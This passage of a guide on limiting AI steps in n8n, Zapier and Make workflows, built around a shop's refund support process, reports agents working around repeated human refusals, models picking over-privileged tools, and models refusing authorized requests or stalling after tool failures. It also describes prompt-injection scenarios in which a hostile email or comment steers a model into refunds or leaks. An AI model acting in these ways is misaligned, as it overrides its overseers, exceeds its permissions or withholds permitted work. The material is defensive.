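- If it allows a node, a project's own policy can still block it.
- If it delegates a node, the node stays blocked until a project administrator allows it for their team.

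n8n checks these policies when someone saves, publishes or runs a workflow, and when an agent uses a tool. A new rule takes effect within about a second and also covers workflows that people built earlier. An administrator could delegate the HTTP Request node and allow it only in a project where experienced colleagues work. But a rule can't distinguish between a node's operations. If it allows the Gmail node, builders can use that node to delete mail as well as to reply.

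People who run their own server can instead use an older setting, `NODES_EXCLUDE`. According to n8n's *Block specific nodes*, n8n doesn't load the nodes on this list, which makes the setting the stronger option for nodes that must never run. By default, the list includes the Execute Command node, which runs commands on the server. The setting applies to the whole instance, with no exceptions for particular projects.

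### Giving the model a fixed workflow instead of a credential

A builder can set much tighter limits by putting an action in a separate workflow and giving the model that workflow as a tool. For the shop's refunds, it would work like this:

1. The model calls the tool with an order number. An expression adds the sender's address from the trigger, and the model can't change it.
2. n8n starts the inner workflow with those two values.
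3. The inner workflow looks up the order with its own credential. It checks that the order belongs to that address, that the shop hasn't refunded it and that the price is under a limit.
4. If every check passes, it refunds the price paid, using the refund secret. It then tells the model only whether the refund went through.

The AI step has no credential for the refund system, so the model can't send requests to that system directly. It can still cause a refund, but only one that the inner workflow allows. If the sender has two eligible orders, the model could cause only those two refunds. With the original webhook tool, it could refund any amount on any order.

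If Maya let the model fill in the address as well, a stranger's email could cause it to enter another customer's address, and the ownership check would pass.

n8n warns that a live agent can't call an unpublished inner workflow. The call fails and the model receives the error text as the tool's result, so it might tell a customer that the shop has no record of their order.

As long as the refund is a tool, the model controls when and how often it is called. Maya can remove that control too by having the AI step return a proposed refund, which fixed steps check and carry out after the model finishes.

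### The support workflow, rebuilt

In the rebuilt workflow, the AI step has two tools, both of them inner workflows that only read. One returns the sender's customer record, and the other returns the sender's recent orders. An expression supplies the address for both, so the model has nothing to fill in. A run then goes as follows:

1. The trigger starts a run for one email.
2. The AI step reads the email, uses the two lookups and returns a draft reply. If it thinks a refund is due, it also returns an order number.
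3. Fixed steps check that the order belongs to the sender, that the shop hasn't refunded it and that it cost no more than $50. They take the amount from the order API and call the webhook once. If any check fails, the case goes to Maya.
4. A fixed step sends the draft to the sender, in the same thread.
5. Another fixed step posts a standard note to the support channel, with the order number and the outcome but no text from the model.

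| Service | What the model could do before | What the model can do now | What the fixed steps do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read all mail, send to anyone, delete any message | Nothing, though it receives the current email | Reply once in the same thread |
| Team chat | Read and post in every channel the bot has joined | Nothing | Post a standard note in one channel |
| Customer records | Read, change, export and delete every record | Read the sender's record | Match the sender to their orders |
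| Refund webhook | Request refunds of any amount, on any order | Propose one refund | Refund the price paid, up to $50, once per order |
| Production order API | Read every order, change addresses, cancel orders | Read the sender's orders | Check the order before a refund |

The original step had 16 read-to-write pairs. The model can now read from two services and write to none, so the earlier formula gives 2 × 0 − 0 = 0 pairs. The number would stay at zero no matter how many read-only lookups Maya added.

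With zero pairs, the model can't choose where data goes, although the draft still carries information outside. Because both lookups return only the sender's data, a stranger who takes control of the model can retrieve only their own order history. The standard note also keeps the stranger's words out of the staff chat, where another workflow might treat them as the shop's own.

All this depends on the lookups using the right address. Tool expressions in n8n always use the first item, so each run must handle exactly one email. Otherwise, the workflow could send the first customer's data to other customers.

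People can also forge a sender's address, so the workflow should reply only to the address it used for the lookups, even if the message gives a different reply address. A forger would then receive nothing, though the real customer might get a puzzling email and a refund they never requested.

The model can still write a misleading reply, such as one that promises a replacement the shop doesn't offer or describes a delayed parcel as delivered. A fixed step can add the sentence about the refund after the refund system responds, but the model might still include an incorrect statement about the refund in its draft.

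The AI step can also propose a refund that the shop's policy doesn't cover. If the order is the sender's own and cost $50 or less, the checks will let the refund through. Customers who noticed this could claim that every cheap item had arrived broken. With a daily limit of $300, the shop could still lose $9,000 over 30 days if nobody reviews the refunds.

The workflow as a whole still reads untrusted text, uses private data and sends email, so it would still need supervision under Meta's Rule of Two. The rule doesn't distinguish between a step that can open every customer's record and one that can open only the sender's, but limiting the step to the sender's record protects the other customers.

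Rebuilding the workflow doesn't limit what a breach of the server would expose, because n8n still stores all the credentials. Maya also has to replace the full-access mailbox token with the separate viewing and sending scopes, and use read-only keys for the customer records and orders if those services offer them. The webhook's own code should also check refunds, since anyone who steals the secret can call the webhook without going through the workflow.

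### Granting access for each task

The support step's access can be this narrow because Maya knows what every run is for. An assistant that both fixes software and books travel needs different access for each job, so a fixed set of permissions that covers both allows more than either job needs.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose "elastic least privilege" for agents of this kind. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more, within limits its owner has set. Each addition is a lease that ends automatically and uses part of a budget that refills over time. A ceiling forbids certain combinations outright, including having all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two together.

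The cost makes broad or risky access more expensive. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

cost = s × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), with s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where each w is the weight of one permission the agent has added: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of Meta's three properties, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price.

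In their example, an agent fixes a failing build in a public repository. It has read public comments, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write in public adds a second property, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 14 with the surcharge. An agent that reads for six minutes and then reads and writes for six uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. If it had requested both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 20 × 12 = 240 units.

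In a second example, a hostile comment contains instructions for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets into eight private repositories before its budget runs out, so a budget can still leave a lot exposed. The ceiling prevents the leak by banning the dangerous combination of properties, which stops the agent from publishing anything. Both examples come from a short simulation with numbers chosen for illustration, and nobody has built the system yet. The system would also refuse the shop's original support step, which needs all three properties, unless the owner approved an exception.

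The proposal relies partly on models choosing less access when they can see the drawbacks of having more. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that models often choose tools with more privilege than a task needs, especially after another tool has failed temporarily. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) used the same 544 scenarios to test whether labels help. Each scenario has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job. Each ordinary tool fails the first time the model calls it and works the second time.

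Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. They halved the share of scenarios in which the model Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, from 38.4% to 19.1%, but it often used one later instead. With labels and an instruction to prefer the least privilege, it finished 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used the powerful tools, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually stopped after each ordinary tool had failed once. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as an easy addition to enforcement.

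Models can also be too strict when they judge who has authorized what. In *SudoBench* (2026), four models, including GPT-5.4, refused 98–100% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33–61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones. Newer models may do better, but either pattern would be a problem in a shop's refund system.

### How well enforced limits work

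A limit outside the model works even when the model makes the wrong choice. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, let five small models read hostile text during 128 tasks and recorded what each one tried to do next. Hagverdiyev sent each request once with a broad token and once with tokens limited to the task. Of the 2,054 actions the models chose outside their task, the broad token allowed 1,649 and the limited tokens allowed none.

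Hagverdiyev wrote the limits by hand for each task, and the attacks all asked for something outside them, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. The experiment does show that limits needn't stop useful work. The limited tokens never blocked a permitted request. After a refusal, the models carried on safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, though Hagverdiyev didn't check whether they finished the task correctly. A smaller test on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents, did measure completion. With hostile text present, agents finished 5 of 24 tasks with broad tokens and 6 of 24 with limited ones, but the sample is too small for a firm comparison.

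Writing limits by hand for every task isn't practical, so other researchers have tried to automate it. In Shi, He and colleagues' *Progent* (2025), a language model reads the user's task and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values. Ordinary code then checks every call against these rules. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A logic program lets any change that narrows access take effect at once, but holds any change that widens it until someone approves.

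On AgentDojo, Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks completed. Changes that widened the agent's permissions were all approved automatically, but they made up only 6% of changes. These tests used GPT-4o, which is now old. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted more attacks without Progent, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Shi and colleagues point out that Progent can't stop an attack that only changes what the agent writes, so it wouldn't prevent a misleading reply to a customer.

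In Sharma and colleagues' system, each service works out from the user's task which calls to expect. If a user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase would send only that amount, and only to Citi. Citi would sign the balance so that the agent couldn't change it. In tests, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. It requires every service to take part and run a language model, and it assumes that the task is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it.

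*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a small classifier that predicts which of 15 permissions a task needs. In a fictional company, limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by severity. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. But about 21% of tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed, more than twice the limit Noyan had set beforehand for a usable system.

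These three systems all set an agent's access based on the text of its task, which works best when a trusted person wrote the task. In the shop, the closest thing to a task is the stranger's email. If the email determined the support step's access, an attacker could ask for more. It is safer to base that access on Maya's description of the job, which is the same for every email, and the sender's address. The rebuilt workflow enforces both with ordinary steps.

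### An older version of the problem

Researchers measured over-broad tokens on automation platforms long before those platforms had AI steps. In *Decoupled-IFTTT*, Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2017) studied If This Then That (IFTTT), which runs rules such as "if there is a smoke alarm, turn off my oven". They tested 24 of its connections to other services in detail and found that 18 could do things no IFTTT rule needed. The Google Drive connection, for example, could delete files, although IFTTT had no delete action. Users could do little about this, because 122 of the 128 services examined only let them accept every requested permission or none.

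Fernandes and colleagues proposed a separate token for each rule. The oven's maker would accept the token only for turning off the oven, and only with signed proof that the alarm had recently gone off. An attacker who took over the platform could then only run the rules users had already made. In their prototype, this added less than 15 milliseconds to each run.

Such a token would help if n8n were breached, whereas narrower tools would not. It would suit an AI step less well, because a signature on the customer's email can't authenticate a model's reply. Every connected service would also have to change to support it, and builders on n8n or Zapier still mostly have to choose from the scopes each service offers.

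### What narrowing costs

Those scopes are often coarse, and sometimes none of them is clearly the narrowest. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. There was no single smallest set of permissions for 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30% of the tasks in Microsoft Graph, which covers services such as Outlook. These rates may be higher or lower for agents in real use.

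For example, one scope that allows reading project information in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, covers 286 operations in 10 services, and some of those operations change data. Another is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. The read-only scope is the better choice for someone worried about damage, while someone worried about leaks might prefer the first.

Ratings don't always help either. For one task in Microsoft Graph, a builder can choose between a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses where an API accepts requests) and one that reaches 11, but Microsoft gives both its highest privilege rating. AI assistants aren't a reliable guide yet. When Xu asked six leading models to choose between permissions, 22.1% of the time another option scored at least as well as their pick on all four measures of risk.

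Narrowing also takes work. Setting up the original support step only required choosing five credentials from lists, while the rebuilt one needs two inner workflows, several fixed steps and changes to the webhook's code. Maya has to test all of these again when the order API changes. A small shop might reasonably start with the refund checks and the mailbox scopes, which prevent the worst losses, and leave the rest for later.

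The narrower workflow also handles fewer requests by itself. For example, it can't find an order that a customer placed from a different email address, so Maya has to handle those cases herself. If there are many, she will be tempted to attach a broad tool again.

Node type policies, end-user credentials and n8n's support for token exchange all require a paid Enterprise plan. The rebuilt workflow uses none of them, so a small shop can build it, but nothing then stops a colleague who can edit the workflow from attaching an HTTP Request tool later. On her own server, Maya could exclude the HTTP Request node with `NODES_EXCLUDE`, but her fixed steps probably need it to call the order API and the refund webhook.

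## What approvals, filters and logs add

The fixed checks in the rebuilt workflow can't determine whether a kettle arrived broken. Maya might notice that the same customer has reported five broken kettles since spring, so it can be worth asking her before issuing a refund.

### How n8n asks for approval

n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* explains how a builder can require approval for individual tools. With the shop's original refund tool, a run would go like this:

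1. The model returns a call to the refund tool, with an order number and an amount.
2. n8n pauses the run and sends a request through a channel the builder has chosen, such as Slack, Gmail or Telegram.
3. The reviewer sees the tool's name and the values the model supplied.
4. If the reviewer approves, n8n makes the call with those values. If the reviewer denies the request, n8n cancels the call and tells the model.

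n8n enforces the pause itself, so it works whatever the model has read. But it covers only the tools that the builder has connected to the review step. If an HTTP Request tool could also call the refund webhook, the model could use that without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a case where a refusal didn't settle the matter: in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee's agent carried on with a different approach after several refusals. n8n advises builders to explain in the system message which tools need approval and how the model should respond to a denial.

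### What the reviewer can't see

Suppose the model enters order 7312 instead of 7321 and is about to refund another customer's $240 coffee machine. n8n's sample message to the reviewer contains only the tool's name and the model's values, so Maya would see something like "Refund, order 7312, $240", which doesn't look wrong. The customer's email would show her that the customer wrote about a kettle, but the message includes the email only if the builder adds it.

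A narrower tool can make this worse. If an inner workflow looks up the price, the model supplies only an order number, so the sample message would show Maya only that number.

The email is easy to add, because an expression can copy it from the trigger. The order's details require a lookup, so it is simpler to put the approval in the fixed steps after the AI step, once the workflow has fetched the order. The request can then show the email, the product, the price paid and any earlier refunds. Earlier refunds matter because a call repeated after a late response looks just like the first one, and Maya might approve it thinking her first click hadn't worked. The order and refund details should come from the order API, because a summary by the model could repeat the model's mistake.

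In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much such context helps. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's rules. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool were both permitted, so only the file's history revealed the problem.

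| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The values, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

n8n's sample message is closest to the second row. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the overall trend favours showing more. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. They might do worse in a real shop, where bad requests are much rarer and a reviewer has less reason to expect one.

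### Approval on Zapier and Make

Besides the approval setting on an AI step's tools, Zapier has a Request Approval action that pauses a Zap at a fixed point. According to Zapier, the builder chooses which fields the reviewer sees and can let the reviewer edit them, so Maya could correct an amount instead of rejecting the refund. If this action comes after an AI step, though, any tools the model used in that step have already run, so Maya could hold back the reply but not the refund.

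The builder chooses whether the Zap stops or continues if the reviewer declines, and separately if nobody answers in time. A Zap that continues could pay a refund that Maya had declined, unless a later step checks that the decision was "approved". For refunds, the builder should set the Zap to stop in both cases.

Reviewers need a Zapier account and access to the Zap, and people on a Pro plan can send requests only to themselves. *Human-guided AI* (Kotob, 2025) describes a similar action in Slack, where the builder can name who may respond.

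According to Make's *Human in the Loop*, its approval app is available only to Enterprise customers invited to a closed beta. Make describes one module that creates a review request and returns a web address for the reviewer, and another that starts a second scenario when the reviewer approves, adjusts or cancels the request. The refund therefore belongs in the second scenario, after a check that the reviewer didn't cancel. Other customers can connect an outside review service such as gotoHuman, which Make lists among its apps.

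Zapier's *Build up a permission policy for your SDK clients* describes an experimental option for hand-built agents that use Zapier's connections. The option turns each approval into a standing rule. The person usually approves either reading alone or reading and writing, and Zapier doesn't ask again about requests the rule covers. Approving one harmless change could therefore permit later changes that nobody has seen. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval while the agent was running. They object to "always allow" buttons for the same reason, since each click widens the agent's access and nothing later narrows it.

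### What happens after many requests

People who are prompted often enough approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

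In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is better evidence of inattention than a high approval rate, because most of the commands people are asked to approve are probably safe.

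The testers worked in a test environment with no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than usual. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Still, other researchers have found signs of the same habit over longer periods. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and they wrote fewer comments. Approval of code by human authors in the same projects fell over the period. An improvement in the agents' code would justify some of the extra trust, but Yu and colleagues couldn't measure whether there had been one.

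Interruptions also lead people to switch approval off. Of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. Prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files contributed to 31 of the reported incidents, some of which were also among the 80.

Most of this evidence comes from programmers, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people outside the software industry. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of these seven. They spent about eight seconds on each decision and saw only 18 requests, so long-term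 fatigue can't explain why they allowed the rest. A more likely reason is that many of the extra actions sounded helpful.

Yan also let one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so the rules clearly didn't spare people many decisions. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the people who approved everything individually, but the comparison is less reliable because Yan assigned some later participants only to this group.

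A refund request should be easier for Maya to review than a coding prompt because it is rarer, includes a sum of money, and interrupts a task she isn't doing herself. But she hasn't been watching the conversation, so she depends on the information in the message.

The builder largely decides how many approval requests there are. Suppose the shop handles 40 refund cases a day, with five tool calls in each. If every call needed approval, Maya would get 200 requests a day and, at 33 seconds each, spend almost two hours on them. With one request per case, she would spend 22 minutes a day. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people think harder about one proposal than about a stream of small steps.

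*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that safety peaked when the system sent the reviewer only some of the agent's actions, so asking for approval of every action can be less safe. The study's reviewers also agreed only moderately about which of 125 actions were risky, so Maya and Ben might reasonably disagree about which actions need approval.

A company can test whether its reviewers are still paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's workload and adding deliberate errors to the requests to see who catches them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Maya could occasionally have the workflow send her a request for a test order with the wrong product. The refund system would have to reject that order even if she approved it.

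### What filters check

A filter automatically examines text or a tool call and blocks anything it classes as dangerous. n8n's *Guardrails* describes a node that a builder can place before an AI step, after it, or both. Some of its checks use fixed patterns, such as a list of forbidden words or a list of permitted web addresses. Others use a language model, for example to judge whether the text is an attempt to get around the AI's safety rules. When a check finds something, the node sends the text down a separate "Fail" branch. It can also replace items such as card numbers with placeholders and let the rest through.

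For the shop, the web address check is probably the most useful. If replies may contain links only to the shop and its delivery company, an attacker can't use a link to another site to carry data out. The check for personal data is less helpful, because a good reply may include the customer's own address, and the node can't determine whose address it is.

A node before the AI step can check the customer's email but not the old messages and customer records that the model reads later through its tools. A node after the step can stop a bad reply, but if the model has a refund tool, it may already have issued a refund.

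The builder also chooses how confident the model must be before it flags a text. n8n describes a higher threshold as stricter, but a filter that needs more confidence to flag a text should flag fewer texts. A builder should test the setting on a few real emails before relying on it.

Zapier has similar checks for personal data and hostile instructions. It warns that they can miss novel attacks and flag harmless text. According to Zapier, the check in Zapier Agents is a tool that the agent uses when its instructions call for it. A hostile email that took control of the agent might therefore also make it skip the check. In an ordinary Zap, the builder can make the check a separate step, which the model can't skip.

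Other filters check the model's actions before they happen. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* compares tool calls with the user's request, and would flag a money transfer if the user had only asked about the weather. It doesn't flag related actions that help with the request. A refund is always related to a refund case, so a filter like this would probably let an incorrect refund through.

### How often filters are right

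Neither n8n nor Zapier gives detection rates in its descriptions of these checks. Anthropic has published figures for the filter that replaces permission prompts in Claude Code. The filter receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so neither can lead it to approve an action. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first flagged.

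In the March tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by mistake. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its authority. That 17% is only about nine misses, so the true rate is uncertain. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

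This weakness could be serious in a support workflow. n8n passes the customer's email to the model as the user's message, so a filter that checks the user's message for consent would find the sender's request. The builder would have to give the filter Maya's rules as the source of authority instead.

In August, Anthropic reported that the share of artificial attacks the filter missed in tests by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after changes. In the experiment with paid testers, the filter blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that the filter would have allowed, so adding human review to the filter would have raised the total to 943.

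A separate test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, measured how much a filter adds to a model's own resistance. Hostile text succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts without a filter and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models without a filter, and none succeeded with one. Attackers who adapt their text to a particular filter lower its detection rate.

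False alarms matter as much as misses when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 emails a month, two of them hostile. A filter with a 0.4% false-alarm rate would flag about four harmless emails. At 8.5%, the rate for Anthropic's first stage alone, it would flag about 85, and whoever checked them would soon expect every alarm to be false. These rates come from coding work, so the shop would have to measure its own.

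### What a useful log holds

After a bad refund, Maya needs to know what happened and what else went wrong. The record below is for the coffee machine the shop refunded by mistake.

| What to record | Entry for this refund | What Maya can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what started the run | An email from the kettle customer | Which case it belongs to, whoever's account the workflow used |
| Input | The full email, and the version of the instructions | Whether the customer gave the wrong number or the model misread it |
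| Tool call | Refund, order 7312, $240 | What the shop needs to reverse |
| Credential | The name and ID of the refund secret | Which other runs used the same access |
| Approval | Maya, after six seconds | Whether anyone had time to check |
| Result | Paid, with a payment reference | Whether the money left the account |

The platform should write this record, not the model. Hossain and colleagues' system does this, recording the calls the agent actually makes and the data each file came from. It also has a separate verdict for missing evidence, instead of treating it as safe. Similarly, the result field in the shop's log should not record "no answer" as "failed", because someone may then pay the refund again.

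n8n's *AI Security Monitoring* (2026) adds measurements such as response times, and recommends forwarding unusual patterns to the system a company's security team already watches. A small shop has no such team, but it can still send Maya a message when refunds exceed their usual number.

Logs are useful only if they are kept long enough. Zapier keeps the data in Zap runs for 29 to 69 days, and Enterprise customers can shorten this to as little as seven days. The developer who noticed an unnecessary cloud bill after six months would have found the data already deleted. But a longer log also holds copies of more customers' emails, which a thief could read. The shop could keep full emails in the log for a few weeks and the other fields for longer.

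A log by itself only helps after the event. It can show which customers to warn and which refunds to reclaim, but it can't unsend an email. An alert shortens the delay before someone notices, though not by enough to have saved PocketOS's database. If a thief uses a copied key from another computer, n8n's log won't record it, so Maya would have to check the order system's log.

Software can use the record to stop the next action. When Hossain and colleagues let their system block calls based on what it had recorded, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The system missed about one in nine of the violations in their tests, so a person relying on its warnings would not be alerted to those.

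### Which measure suits which action

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible or high-impact ones. The number of approval requests also matters, because Maya can't carefully read hundreds a day.

| Kind of action | Example in the shop | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Posting a note in the staff chat | Let it run, log it and check a sample |
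| Irreversible and rare | Refunding more than $50, deleting a customer's record | Approval with the full context, and no action if nobody answers |
| Irreversible and frequent | Replying to customers, making small refunds | Fixed limits and filters, with approval only for unusual cases |

The last row is the hardest because Maya can't read every reply before it goes out. The workflow therefore has to limit what a reply can reveal, and a filter can hold back any with unexpected links. She can then read a sample of the rest to see what the filter misses.

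Delaying an irreversible action can also leave time to cancel it. Railway, for example, gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions. The shop could hold small refunds until the evening and send Maya one list showing the product, the price and the customer's complaint for each. She could remove the doubtful ones, and she would notice five claims for broken kettles from one customer more easily on a list than in five separate messages. Customers would wait a few hours longer for their money. The same delay would be less acceptable for a reply about a parcel due that afternoon.
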